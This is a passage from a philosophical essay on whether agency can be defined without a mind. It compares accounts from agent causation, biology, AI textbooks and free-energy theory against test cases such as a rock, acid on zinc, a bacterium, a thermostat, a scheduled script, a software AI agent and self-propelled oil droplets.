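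Alvarez and Hyman accept that the regress defeats the idea that agents cause their actions, so they give it up. On their view, when a woman raises her arm, she causes her arm to rise, and her action is her *causing* it to rise. They and others can answer the charge of emptiness by saying that they never meant to define action in simpler terms. Hyman calls his definition "connective", meaning that it shows how ideas such as power, change and action relate to one another.

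A third objection is that things have their powers only because of their properties. A car resting against a wall doesn't demolish it, so when a moving car does, perhaps the cause is its momentum rather than the car itself. *Agency, Causality and Properties* questions the underlying assumption that turning from a thing to its properties always gives a fuller and more accurate account. Similarly, Alvarez and Hyman say that we can explain why acid is able to corrode metal by describing the events that occur when it does so, and that this explanation complements the statement that the acid corroded the metal. According to Bianchi, Hyman's 2015 book also treats the two kinds of causation as complementary or interdependent.

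These replies are good enough to keep agent causation viable, but the theory gives no reason to treat the bacterium differently from the acid. Bianchi distinguishes a classical version from a broad one. In the classical version, only free agents have the special power, which excludes both bacteria and acid. In the broad version, things in general cause changes by exercising their powers, which includes both. The theory also requires the cause to be a persisting thing, which a computer clearly is, but it is less clear that a running program is one.

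### Animals that settle what happens

Steward's own view would count animals, as well as people, among the things that can start a change. According to its summary on PhilArchive, her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) argues that agency itself, including powers that animals have, is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. She attributes these powers to the way living things are organised, without appealing to a soul.

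The central idea is that an agent *settles* something. Until the dog turns left, nothing has fixed which way it will turn, and the dog fixes this by turning. This gives a clear sense in which something starts with the dog. The dog doesn't have to add energy to the world, so Hyman's complaint about miracles doesn't apply. The idea also extends Reid's two-way power, the power to do a thing or not, to creatures Reid would have excluded.

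Steward's account makes agency depend on a disputed question about physics. If determinism is true, the account implies that no dog or person has ever done anything. Most people would sooner conclude that Steward had misdescribed what dogs do than accept this.

It is also not enough for determinism to be false. If earlier events only make a choice probable, it can seem that nothing settles the choice at all, a problem that Bianchi sets out for human decisions. The same problem arises in a simpler form for many swimming bacteria, which alternate at random between swimming straight and tumbling, and tumble less often when conditions are improving. Two identical bacteria in the same water can tumble at different moments. If the chance involved is genuine, either of them could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, but so could the radium atom. The theory needs the *organism*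 to settle what happens, and appealing to chance doesn't explain how it does so.

### Organisms as causes

Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, in *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), try to explain agent causation using only ordinary biology. They propose eight criteria, each a matter of degree, for a system to be a cause in its own right. The criteria include whether the system persists, whether some of its activity comes from within, whether it works as an integrated whole and whether its history shapes what it does.

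Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* reports Mitchell's view that all living organisms can act as causes and are not merely vehicles steered by their genes. In the essay's example, we would say that you made your coffee this morning, not that your atoms or genes did.

That is a good answer to someone who thinks that only the smallest parts of a thing do anything, but it doesn't show where the change started. You made the coffee, and your atoms didn't do it instead of you, but an advertisement may have made you want it. Similarly, the whole billiard ball hits the next ball, rather than any particular atom in it, but it only transmits the push.

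The criterion about history is more useful. A swimming bacterium in effect compares the current concentration of food with that of a few seconds ago, so the same drop of sugar affects it differently depending on where it has just been. Where it has been depends partly on how it swam, so if we trace the causes of its movement backwards, we keep finding the bacterium's own earlier states and actions. By contrast, a given volume of acid at a given strength and temperature dissolves zinc in the same way regardless of its history.

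Responding according to its own recent past doesn't make the bacterium an uncaused cause, but it is a reason to say that more of the change comes from the bacterium. Nonliving things can respond this way too. A thermostat does so slightly if it waits five minutes before switching the heater back on.

Some biologists and philosophers think that talk of agency adds nothing here. In a 2025 critique described by Quanta Magazine, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne call biological agency "a concept without a research program". DiFrisco regards talk of an organism's decisions as shorthand for the mechanism that produces its behaviour. We do learn less from being told that a bacterium turned "because of its agency" than from a description of its receptors and motors.

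But the claim about history treats agency as a feature that some mechanisms have and others lack, not as an extra force alongside the mechanism. Samir Okasha's doubt is harder to answer. He suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy word for plasticity, the ability to respond in different ways to the same stimulus, which biologists have always recognised. He may well be right that the feature is familiar, but a familiar feature can still distinguish a bacterium from acid.

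### Guiding a change that something else started

All of these proposals require a change to start, at least in part, with the agent. Kieran Setiya's suggestion that guidance without initiation can be enough for intentional agency would remove that requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the interest in guidance to Harry Frankfurt, who objected in 1978 that the standard theory covers only what precedes an action and leaves out the agent's control during it. Several defenders of the theory have since argued that it can explain guidance too. In Frankfurt's example, a driver lets his car coast downhill. Gravity moves the car, and he may be so content with its speed and direction that he never intervenes. He is still guiding it, because he would brake or steer if it went wrong.

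Guidance depends on what would happen if things went off course, which can be checked without knowing how they began, so the dilemma about prior causes doesn't arise. Whether the driver is guiding the car doesn't depend on who parked it at the top of the hill and released the brake.

Guidance gives better results on the test cases than any reading of "originate". The rock and the acid do nothing to keep a change on course. The bacterium keeps its movement on course by tumbling sooner when it is heading away from food. A script that copies files at two o'clock does not guide the copying unless its author added a check for errors. A software AI agent that checks whether its last attempt at a repair worked, and tries something else if it failed, appears to guide what it is doing, whoever or whatever started its run.

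But accepting guidance as sufficient means giving up step 1 of the argument, that agency is the capacity to originate change. It also goes beyond Setiya, who was writing about intentional agency and made no claim about bacteria. A thermostat would meet this standard as easily as a bacterium, because it corrects the room's temperature whenever the temperature drifts. Anyone who finds that result unwelcome will want to ask where each one's course comes from, since someone else chose the temperature the thermostat maintains.

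## Checking whether a definition excludes anything

Step 3 of the argument is the claim that every physical system seems to qualify as an agent once we drop the requirement of a mind. It runs together three different complaints about a definition:

- Everything qualifies: every physical thing meets the definition.
- Both sides qualify: whenever two things interact, each of them meets the definition, so neither is merely a patient.
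- The label predicts nothing: learning that something is an agent gives us no reason to expect it to behave one way rather than another.

A term can be open to one of these complaints and not the others. Anyone can be a witness, but only some of the people at a crash saw it happen, and the police want to know which ones. By contrast, "first sold on a Tuesday" excludes most things but predicts nothing about the things that fit it.

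### Doing something

Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin (2024), in *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents*, quote the philosopher Samir Okasha's "minimal concept" of agency, "simply that of doing something or behaving". This concept relies on Fred Dretske's distinction between what a creature does and what happens to it. A rat that moves its paw towards a lever does something. If a scientist moves the paw instead, the rat does nothing, even if the paw follows the same path. According to Dretske, the difference is whether the immediate cause of the movement is inside or outside the rat.

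Nearly everything does something at some time. Hearts beat, clocks tick and acid eats metal. Even a rock gives off heat on a cool evening, and the immediate cause is the motion of its own atoms. Species are an exception, since a species that goes extinct doesn't do anything beyond what its members do when they die. So a definition of agency that only requires doing something would exclude species, but it would still be too broad for anyone who wanted to exclude rocks.

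The complaint that both sides qualify is much weaker here, because when the scientist moves the rat's paw, she does something and the rat doesn't. Knowing which of them is moving the paw also helps us predict what will happen if she lets go. The paw will stop if she was moving it, and will probably keep moving if the rat was. So although it is uninformative to call the rat the kind of thing that does things, it is informative to say that the rat made a particular movement.

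### Anything that can be viewed as sensing and acting

Under the best-known definition in computing, from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, an agent is "anything that can be viewed as" taking in information about its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. A program's sensory input consists of keystrokes, file contents and data arriving over a network. Its actions include displaying something on a screen, writing files and sending data.

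Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour by an *agent function*, which gives an action for every possible history of inputs. For a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, the function might be to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. But a rock also has an agent function if we count the forces on it as inputs and its movements as actions. Franklin and Graesser (1996) likewise observed in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that every program is an agent if sensing is just receiving input and acting is just producing output.

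Both sides of an interaction also qualify. We can view a thermostat as sensing the room and acting on it by switching on the heater, but we can also view the room as sensing the heater and acting on the thermostat by warming it.

This would probably not trouble Russell and Norvig, who present the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They note that we could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help us understand it. They think the analysis is useful for machines that have a lot of computing power and make non-trivial decisions.

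That is a sensible attitude for a textbook on how to build things, but it means the definition can't settle whether a software AI agent really is an agent, because it was never meant to settle that about anything. Calling a machine an agent also doesn't help predict its behaviour, since someone who knows its complete agent function can already predict everything it will do. Adding that the machine acts to maximise some measure of success doesn't help by itself, because any behaviour maximises some measure.

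In practice, people tend not to apply even the requirement that an agent perceive. Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin adopt Russell and Norvig's wording, but their classification of agents includes "inactive" ones, which do the same thing whatever happens around them. The script that copies files at two o'clock fits that description. They also list "static" agents, which don't move by themselves, such as a desktop computer.

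Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next time, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. For similar reasons, a spell checker that the user has to start is typically not an agent, though one that monitors the user's typing and corrects errors as they occur might be.

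So a definition can exclude most programs without requiring a mind. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat and a bacterium both meet their definition, and admit that the resulting class is probably too large to be useful without further conditions. A small change to a program can also remove a reason for excluding it. If the two o'clock script copied only the files that had changed since its last copy, what it wrote on Monday would affect what it found on Tuesday, and it would be excluded only because it stops running between copies.

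### Sorting information about the surroundings

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) look for a definition of agency that requires no mind but is not "so minimal as to be trivial". They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model when it later interacts with them. Their definition involves modelling, representation and a norm, all in much weaker senses than usual.

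Modelling requires only that a system sort its inputs into categories. A thermostat that treats temperatures below 19 degrees as too cold and all others as warm enough has a model with two elements. More complex models have more elements and more relations between them.

To represent the surroundings, the categories have to be *about* them. Resemblance can't explain this because it is symmetric. A town resembles its map as much as the map resembles the town, but only the map represents the other. Barzegar and colleagues argue that use explains the direction, because a model represents the surroundings to the extent that it helps the system interact with them.

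A norm is usually a standard by which something can go well or badly, but here it means only that the stored information affects what the system does next.

The system also needs at least two degrees of freedom, or independent ways it can vary, and these must interact with each other. A particle with no parts therefore can't be an agent. Barzegar and colleagues contrast this with the view, which they ascribe to the physicist Carlo Rovelli, that every interacting physical system is an agent. They object that agency would then require so little that one may wonder why anyone should distinguish it from interaction.

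The same objection may also apply to their own account. They accept that a pair of electrons can be an agent, and that even a single electron can be one if it can categorise its surroundings using its position and spin (a magnetic property). They concede that this is counterintuitive. An atom can also qualify if we regard it as a collection of particles, but not if we regard it as a single thing, so the test excludes one way of describing the atom rather than the atom itself.

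Barzegar and colleagues insist that having parts is not enough for agency, and that a system must also organise its information and use it. How much this excludes depends on what counts as use. If someone cracks a rock with a hammer, the crack records where the blow fell, and the next blow may split the rock along it. Acid that has dissolved some zinc is weaker, so it dissolves the next piece more slowly. If a trace that affects what happens later counts as information in use, rocks and acid are agents, as is nearly everything else we can see. If use requires more than that, Barzegar and colleagues need to say what, and it is hard to think of a requirement that excludes a cracked rock but still includes an electron.

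Strictly speaking, then, the account doesn't count everything as an agent, but it clearly excludes none of the nine test cases. It does little better on interactions, since the hammer has dents too. It does better on prediction, because calling something an agent at least implies that its past will affect what it does next. The higher levels of agency that Barzegar and colleagues describe imply more. At one level, a system compares a new input with stored patterns from its past. At a higher one, it simulates situations it has never met.

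### Keeping a statistical boundary

Another way to look for agents is to look for boundaries. The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, uses a statistical idea called a *Markov blanket*, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A set of variables is a blanket between an inside and an outside if, once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside:

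p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

For a bacterium, the blanket would include the receptors through which the water affects it (sensory states) and the motors with which it affects the water (active states). According to the principle, if such a boundary persists, we can describe the inside *as if* it held a guess about the outside and kept improving it. The quantity that this process reduces is the free energy:

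F = −ln p(s) + D

Here s is the state of the senses, and −ln p(s) is how surprising that state is. A state with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 1/1000 about 6.9. D measures how far the guess is from the best guess given s, and it is never negative. Internal changes can reduce D, which resembles perceiving. Actions can bring about a less surprising s, which resembles pursuing a goal. If a bacterium is usually in sugary water, plain water is surprising, and we can describe its swimming back to the sugar as avoiding surprise.

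We can't tell from the mathematics which side is the agent. If we swap the labels, the bacterium's motors become the water's senses, the bacterium's receptors become the water's actuators, and we can describe the water as making inferences about the bacterium. Both sides therefore qualify as agents unless we have another reason to prefer the bacterium.

It is harder to decide whether everything qualifies. A rock's surface lies between its interior and the air. In an online discussion, one supporter of the account argued that a rock is nevertheless "all blanket", because a push on the surface goes straight through to the middle. Another participant didn't see why that should matter, since the interior is still independent of the air once we know the state of the surface. As a rule of thumb, he asked whether a definition of agency counts a black hole as an agent.

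A black hole is a good test because it has about as clear and durable a boundary as anything could have, yet hardly anyone would call it an agent. The supporter speculated that it might be an agent whose actions are all internal. The critic was more careful, and left open whether results like this are due to a problem with the definitions, a problem with our intuitions or just something odd about black holes. The definition seems likely to be at fault, because if it counts anything with a lasting boundary as an agent, it only identifies lasting boundaries.

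In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) object to inferring real boundaries from statistics. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", tools for making inferences with a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real features of the world. Pearl blankets have good empirical support but justify only limited philosophical conclusions. Friston blankets can support the broader conclusions but need strong theoretical assumptions, and researchers often confuse the two. Baltieri (2021), a co-author of the paper, explains that conclusions about what exists need additional metaphysical premises.

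A Markov blanket need not be a physical boundary such as a membrane. Suppose that in a weather model each day's weather depends only on the previous day's. Wednesday's weather is then a Markov blanket between Tuesday's and Thursday's, because once you know Wednesday's weather, Tuesday's tells you nothing more about Thursday's.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about reality from blankets that are only tools. But they think the distinction between these blankets and real ones is too sharp, because it neglects the value of recognising a continuum between them. They may well be right, and a continuum would let the free-energy account treat a bacterium's boundary as more real than Wednesday. But the account would need something other than the equation for a blanket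 to place the two at different points on the continuum, since both satisfy that equation.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, finds that Friston's formulation has a gap even in the more modest task of picking out individual things. The formulation identifies a bounded thing at one moment and then has to match it with a bounded thing at the next. If two oil droplets collide and merge, it doesn't determine which of them, if either, the new droplet is. Biehl instead looks for patterns that extend through time as well as space, in which every part makes every other part more probable. He adds that soap bubbles have this property but are not agents, because an agent must also act, perceive and pursue goals. On this approach, one first finds a thing's boundary and then asks separately whether it is an agent.

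The free-energy description predicts very little without further detail. Its claim is that a thing that persists will tend to stay in the states it is usually in, which is close to what "persists" means. A detailed model of a particular bacterium can predict a lot, but the predictions come from the added detail, as they do with an agent function.

### The definitions applied to the test cases

The people who proposed these definitions discussed only a few of the nine test cases, so most entries below follow from the wording of the definitions. "Disputed" means the wording supports more than one answer.

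| Test case | Does something | Russell and Norvig | Barzegar and colleagues | Free-energy account | Franklin and Graesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | disputed | yes | disputed | disputed | no |
| Acid on zinc | yes | yes | disputed | no | no |
| Hurricane | yes | yes | disputed | yes | no |
| Thermostat | yes | yes | yes | disputed | yes |
| Oil droplet | yes | yes | disputed | yes | disputed |
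| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scheduled script | yes | yes | disputed | disputed | no |
| Software AI agent | yes | yes | yes | disputed | yes |
| Person | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The rock's entry in the first column depends on whether we ask about its fall or the dent it makes. Gravity pulls the rock down, so the immediate cause of the fall is outside the rock, but the rock's own motion and hardness make the dent.

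Every dispute in the third column is about what counts as using information. The script, for instance, distinguishes two o'clock from all other times and acts on the difference. As with the cracked rock, the question is whether this amounts to having a model of its surroundings or whether the script only responds to a trigger, as an alarm clock does.

The free-energy account excludes the acid only because the beaker holds it together. An empty thermostat case keeps its shape just as well as a working thermostat, so the boundary probably has nothing to do with the regulating. For the two programs, it isn't clear where the boundary would be. We could draw it around the program, the computer or the whole data centre, and get different variables each time.

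Only Franklin and Graesser's column clearly excludes anything for not doing the right sort of thing. Its disputed entry is the oil droplet. Some droplets respond to chemical differences in the water and change those differences by moving, so they arguably sense and act. It is less clear whether they have an agenda, because Franklin and Graesser let a software agent's agenda come from its designer and an animal's from evolution, and a droplet has neither a designer nor an evolutionary history.

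### Agent and patient in a single interaction

One defence of a broad definition is that we can still use it to identify who did what to whom. Even if everything can be an agent, a thing might be only a patient in a particular interaction, like the rat whose paw the scientist moves. This answers the complaint that both sides of an interaction qualify as agents. The label also has some predictive value in each case, because we can use it to decide where to intervene. If a program deleted a customer's files, her company will want to know whether the program went wrong or an employee typed the command.

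The defence works for Dretske's distinction, but not for agency in the broadest sense, bringing about a change in something else. Barzegar and colleagues open with a river that gradually erodes the rocks along its banks, and remark that interacting systems change each other. The rocks also change the river's course. Similarly, when a fly hits the windscreen of a lorry, each exerts the same force on the other.

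We could restore the difference between agent and patient by asking which side contains the immediate cause of the movement, although some changes, as with acid and zinc, need both sides equally. This gives more sensible results than measuring which side changes more, which would favour the larger side. The fly's motion changes enormously and the lorry's hardly at all, so the lorry would be the agent and the fly the patient. By the same measure, a woman who pushed against a parked lorry and slid backwards would be the lorry's patient.

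The defence separates the software AI agent from the file it edits in exactly the same way that it separates the scheduled script from the files it copies, so it establishes less about software than it seems to.

### Agency by degrees

Another defence is that agency comes in degrees, so that admitting a nerve cell doesn't put it on a level with a person. Chai and Railton develop this idea more fully than most. They propose that an agent has a profile made up of how far it possesses each of seven capacities:

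- representation: detecting features of its environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it
- goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and directing its resources towards them
- expectation: assigning expected values to those behaviours
- decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis or some other
- planning and self-monitoring: working out and following a sequence of actions over time
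- learning: revising its expectations when things turn out differently
- autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control

They don't rank agents on a single scale, because one system may plan well and learn badly while another does the reverse. Among their examples, the nerve cell and the light switch have very little of any of these capacities, and the grain of sand has none. The sponge larva has more, since it can dodge immediate threats and find a suitable place on a reef to anchor itself, though it can't plan. The robot vacuum cleaner, which turns itself on when dust builds up, has low levels of these capacities, but in different proportions.

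Profiles are a good answer to the complaint that the label "agent" predicts nothing. In still water, the grain of sand sinks and the larva keeps swimming. If we move the light, the larva should turn towards it. Once the vacuum cleaner has learned its map, we expect it to do better in a familiar room than in a strange one, which we wouldn't expect of the light switch. We can make these predictions from the profiles, but could predict much less if we knew only that the larva and the vacuum cleaner were both "agents".

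Treating agency as a matter of degree doesn't by itself answer the complaint that everything qualifies as an agent. Temperature is a matter of degree, and every object has one. The sand gets a zero because it isn't a *system*, which Chai and Railton define as something with functionally organised parts. They say that only systems can be agents, and that some systems aren't. Without that restriction, acid would be hard to exclude, because it too is disposed to give a fixed response to a stimulus, in this case zinc.

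Some software also scores low. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually consider programs that recognise handwritten digits or predict protein structures to be agents, because they only predict and categorise. The scheduled script does act, but it has about as much agency as the light switch. A software AI agent that breaks a repair into steps, tries one and revises its plan scores much higher. This is the first result so far that separates the AI agent from the script by a wide margin, but it doesn't show whether either originates anything.

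Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, offer a simpler measure. They hold that a thing's goal-directedness comes from "fields" outside it, larger structures that direct what is within them, as a chemical gradient directs a bacterium. Its degree of agency depends on how many fields it contains and how deeply they are nested. Because the measure doesn't mention internal goals or expectations, there is less temptation to read a mind into the thing being measured. A rock should score very low. But a hurricane contains thunderstorms, which contain smaller air currents, and it might score too high unless something disqualifies these as fields.

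### What the label is good for

Gardner (2019) argues that a scientific concept is justified by its usefulness, so the concept of an agent should be judged by whether thinking of organisms as agents helps biologists form testable hypotheses. For example, if we treat an animal as trying to spread copies of its genes, we can predict that it will help a sister more readily than a cousin, and then check. Gardner criticises Okasha for concentrating instead on how well "agent" describes living things.

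This responds directly to the complaint that the label predicts nothing, but it doesn't address the other two. The same method might work as well on a gene, which few people would otherwise call an agent. Okasha himself, in Quanta Magazine, distinguishes the idea that organisms are agents from the idea that they only behave as if they were. Successful predictions support the second idea but don't establish the first.

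In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne reject a much stronger claim, that neither an organism's mechanisms nor natural selection can explain its agency. They find it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Their criticism need not count against Gardner, because a biologist who expects an animal to favour its sister is relying on natural selection to explain why.

Biehl gives a blunter reason for thinking that the word "agent" marks a real difference. He observes that the same laws of physics hold everywhere, but a volume of space with a human in it is usually far more dangerous than one without. This is a useful prediction, but it is less obvious that we should make it about a volume containing a thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser's definition also counts as an agent.

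Franklin and Graesser's definition excludes rocks by requiring an agenda, and Chai and Railton's does so by requiring functionally organised parts. Neither requires a mind, so step 3 is false as a general claim. But a thermostat, unlike the bacterium, has its agenda and function only because an engineer designed it to keep a room warm.

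## Adding conditions that admit bacteria and exclude acid

A definition that admits the bacterium but not the thermostat must identify something the bacterium has of its own. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from the everyday idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from this: the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (*individuality*), be the source of its activity in them (*interactional asymmetry*), and act in ways that can go well or badly by a standard of its own (*normativity*). They consider each condition necessary and the three together sufficient.

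### Individuality

An observer can draw a boundary around anything. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues make a similar point about clocks and most robots. People treat a robot as one thing because its parts hold together and the whole does a job its designer wanted done.

They argue that relying on observers leads to a regress, because an observer that is also an agent would need another observer to mark it off, and so on without end. This shows only that some agents must mark themselves off, since the regress could stop at a person, who could then draw the boundary around a clock. They also give a better reason for the condition, which is that a system can't have standards of its own unless there is a system for the standards to belong to.

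A bacterium's chemical reactions build the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. Barandiaran and colleagues generalise this to define a system without referring to an observer. A system is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and in which any process would run down without the rest. Sugar in the water feeds the bacterium's network but isn't part of it, because the bacterium doesn't produce the sugar.

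Acid fails this test because it does not make the beaker that contains it. If the beaker breaks, the acid spreads across the bench. However, the test may sometimes include too much. A beaver maintains its dam, and the pond behind the dam protects the beaver, so by this test the dam seems to be part of the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether surroundings that regularly depend on an agent should count as part of it.

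### Interactional asymmetry

A system and its surroundings always affect each other, so the second condition needs a criterion for when activity comes from the system. Barandiaran and colleagues examine two such criteria.

On one reading, the agent is the side that supplies the energy. This fits many cases. A cell spends energy when it pumps ions (charged particles) across its membrane, but not when water seeps in and bursts it. A bacterium spends energy when it swims, but not when a current carries it along.

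If an agent had to supply the energy for its actions, it would be unclear whether gliding towards a target was something a bird did, because the wind supplies most of the energy and the bird makes only small wing movements. One could reply that these movements use some of the bird's energy and cause it to reach the target. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that this reply uses a different idea of causing, because the wing movements matter for what they control and not for how much energy they supply.

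When 0.65 grams of zinc dissolve in hydrochloric acid, the reaction releases about 1.5 kilojoules of heat, enough to warm 100 grams of water by nearly four degrees. All of that energy comes from the zinc and the acid. Under the energy reading, they therefore qualify as an agent, while it is doubtful that the bird does.

On the other reading, the agent is the side whose changes come first and statistically predict changes on the other side. The usual measures assume that the data's statistics stay constant over time and that effects are roughly proportional to causes. Most of the systems in question may not meet these assumptions. Even where the measures work, they can miss the difference between an action and an accident. Suppose one person dives off a cliff into the sea and another falls. For nearly all of the drop, gravity and air resistance govern both bodies in the same way. The dive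 and the fall differ only in the instant before the drop, and a statistical measure would probably need a large sample of almost identical drops to detect this difference.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causing. They say that an agent *modulates* its interaction with its surroundings, meaning that it changes some of the conditions under which the two affect each other. In symbols:

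dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during an interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its surroundings and Q is the set of conditions that govern how each affects the other. The first two equations are symmetric between the agent and its surroundings. The third is asymmetric because the agent's state changes some of the conditions, p, and the surroundings typically do nothing similar. For the diver, p includes her contact with the ground. Her leg muscles end that contact, and gravity then pulls her down. A bird that tilts its wings changes how the same wind moves it. The interval T is there because an agent need not change p all the time. The diver, for example, can do very little about her path once she is in the air.

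This handles the bird and the diver well, but Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often has to choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as a variable. For example, acid roughens the surface of zinc, which exposes more metal and can speed up the reaction. If a modeller treated surface area as a condition, the zinc would be modulating its interaction with the acid. A thermostat meets the requirement without such a contrived choice, since it changes whether the heater warms the room. Barandiaran and colleagues suspect that a better account of asymmetry would have to connect it with norms.

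### Normativity

A person with Parkinson's disease may have a tremor. Her body produces and powers the movement, but shaking isn't something she does. Barandiaran and colleagues explain this by saying that no norm of hers governs the tremor. Anything with a norm can fail to meet it. A bacterium, for example, can fail to find food, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

A system's own norm can be met without the system being the agent. When a cat warms her kitten to the temperature it needs, the norm is the kitten's own, but the kitten is not the agent because the cat does the warming.

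Barandiaran and colleagues trace the norm to self-maintenance. A bacterium's reactions would run down if nothing kept them going, so some conditions are good for the bacterium and others are bad. They take this idea partly from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that a living thing, unlike a stone, has to keep doing something to go on existing. In their full definition, an agent is a self-maintaining network that changes its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of its own processes.

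This condition excludes the thermostat, because the temperature standard belongs to whoever set the dial. If the heater breaks and the room cools to five degrees, the people in the room suffer, but the thermostat is undamaged.

It is less clear how the definition covers a person who turns on a light to read, since she won't die if she doesn't read. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for self-maintaining networks other than bodies, including habits. A habit of reading in the evening would fade if she never read, and each evening's reading strengthens it, so in a sense the habit maintains itself. But people also do some things only once. If she turns on the light to read a letter from a stranger, it is hard to find a habit that this action maintains.

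### Three rival accounts

In 2000, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman held that an agent can reproduce itself and carries out at least one *work cycle*. A supply of energy is not enough for this, because energy does useful work only if something channels it. Gunpowder that burns on open ground just gives off heat, but in a cannon it drives out a ball. Unlike a cannon, a cell uses some of its work to build and repair the structures that channel its energy, so the cycle can repeat.

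This excludes the acid for a good reason. The zinc and the acid release energy, but they build nothing that channels it. The hydrogen they give off could drive a piston only if someone else made the cylinder. Kauffman's account may also handle the gliding bird better than Barandiaran and colleagues suggest, because the bird's own body built the wing that channels the wind's energy. The reproduction requirement is harder to defend, since a mule can pull a cart but can't have offspring.

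Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, philosophers of biology, focus less on energy and more on how the channelling structures, which they call *constraints*, depend on one another. Blood vessels, for example, direct the flow of blood without being part of what flows. An organism has *closure of constraints* because its constraints maintain each other. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, use organs as an example. The lungs take in oxygen, and the heart pumps the blood that carries it to every cell, including those of the lungs. An agent must have closure and also act on its surroundings to its own benefit. Barandiaran and colleagues give a similar account, which differs mainly in allowing self-maintaining networks that have nothing to do with metabolism.

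Unlike the other accounts, Babcock and McShea separate having a goal from being an agent. They call a system goal-directed if it tends to return to its course after a disturbance and to reach the same end from different starting points. By this standard, a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity takes it to the bottom wherever it starts. But the rock has no agency, or at most a negligible amount, because nothing inside it directs anything else inside it. They compare the rock to a swimmer whom a rip current carries away from the beach whatever he does. Another swimmer might leave the same beach to get away from noisy children, but her direction comes from her own wish for quiet.

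Babcock and McShea hold that a bacterium has *more* agency in plain water than in a food gradient, because in plain water nothing outside directs it. They accept that such a bacterium eventually starves, and say that more agency isn't always better. They expect Moreno and Mossio to say that its aimless swimming isn't agency, because it does nothing for the bacterium's survival. But Moreno and Mossio may not have to say this. A bacterium in plain water finds food only if it keeps wandering, so it may need to wander to survive.

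### From acid to a swimming bacterium

The conditions are easier to judge on a series of cases that come gradually closer to life. Acid on zinc, the case furthest from life, meets none of the conditions unless a modeller applies the asymmetry condition loosely. The reaction even tends to shorten its own duration, because the heat it gives off makes it use up the zinc faster.

The next case is droplets that follow a gradient. In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (2010), Lagzi, Soh and colleagues placed oil droplets in a maze with acid at one exit, and the droplets took the shortest path to the acid. The maze was about 16 millimetres square, according to *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm* (2016), and the droplet had a volume of one microlitre, so it was about 1.2 millimetres across. It moved at about a millimetre per second, according to the chemistry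 blog post *The Chemotactic Droplet*. The acid spreads through the alkaline liquid in the maze and makes the surface tension around the droplet uneven. Liquid then flows from low tension to high and carries the droplet along.

This can look purposeful to a spectator. A news report reposted in Neatorama's *humans and rats can traverse a maze* (2010) describes a droplet that went the wrong way twice and corrected itself. But Hanczyc (2014), in *Droplets*, compares such droplets to a ball rolling down a hill. They don't move unless someone has set up a gradient, and they stop when they reach the state of lowest energy. Under that description, the maze directs the droplet, and the droplet fails the asymmetry condition.

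Other droplets swim even when the liquid around them is the same everywhere. *Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers* (2016) describes such droplets in a maze whose shortest route was 6 millimetres. Without a gradient of surfactant (a soap-like chemical), the droplets that got through travelled 15.5 millimetres on average. With the gradient, they travelled 9.2 millimetres. So the droplets didn't need the gradient to move, though it shortened their route.

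In 2007, Hanczyc and colleagues made a droplet that carries its own fuel. The fuel, oleic anhydride, reacts with alkaline water at the droplet's surface and turns into a surfactant. This makes the surface tension uneven, which moves the droplet, and the movement brings fresh liquid to the surface and leaves the waste behind. The droplet creates the gradient it follows. It can move for minutes or hours, until it runs out of fuel or waste builds up around it. A later type takes its fuel from the water, and one of its developers told Chemistry World that it could keep moving as long as someone added fuel.

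With these droplets, the asymmetry condition begins to hold, because the movement changes the conditions under which the droplet and the water interact. The other two conditions are harder to judge. Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, points out that a droplet of oil in water, like a rock, lasts until something destroys it, without having to do anything. The combination of the reaction, the flow along the surface and the movement does have to keep going, and each of the three supports the others. In Egbert's computer model, this combination carries the droplet towards places where the reaction runs better. If there is an agent here, it is a process on the surface of the droplet and not the droplet itself, which fits the idea that an individual is a network of processes.

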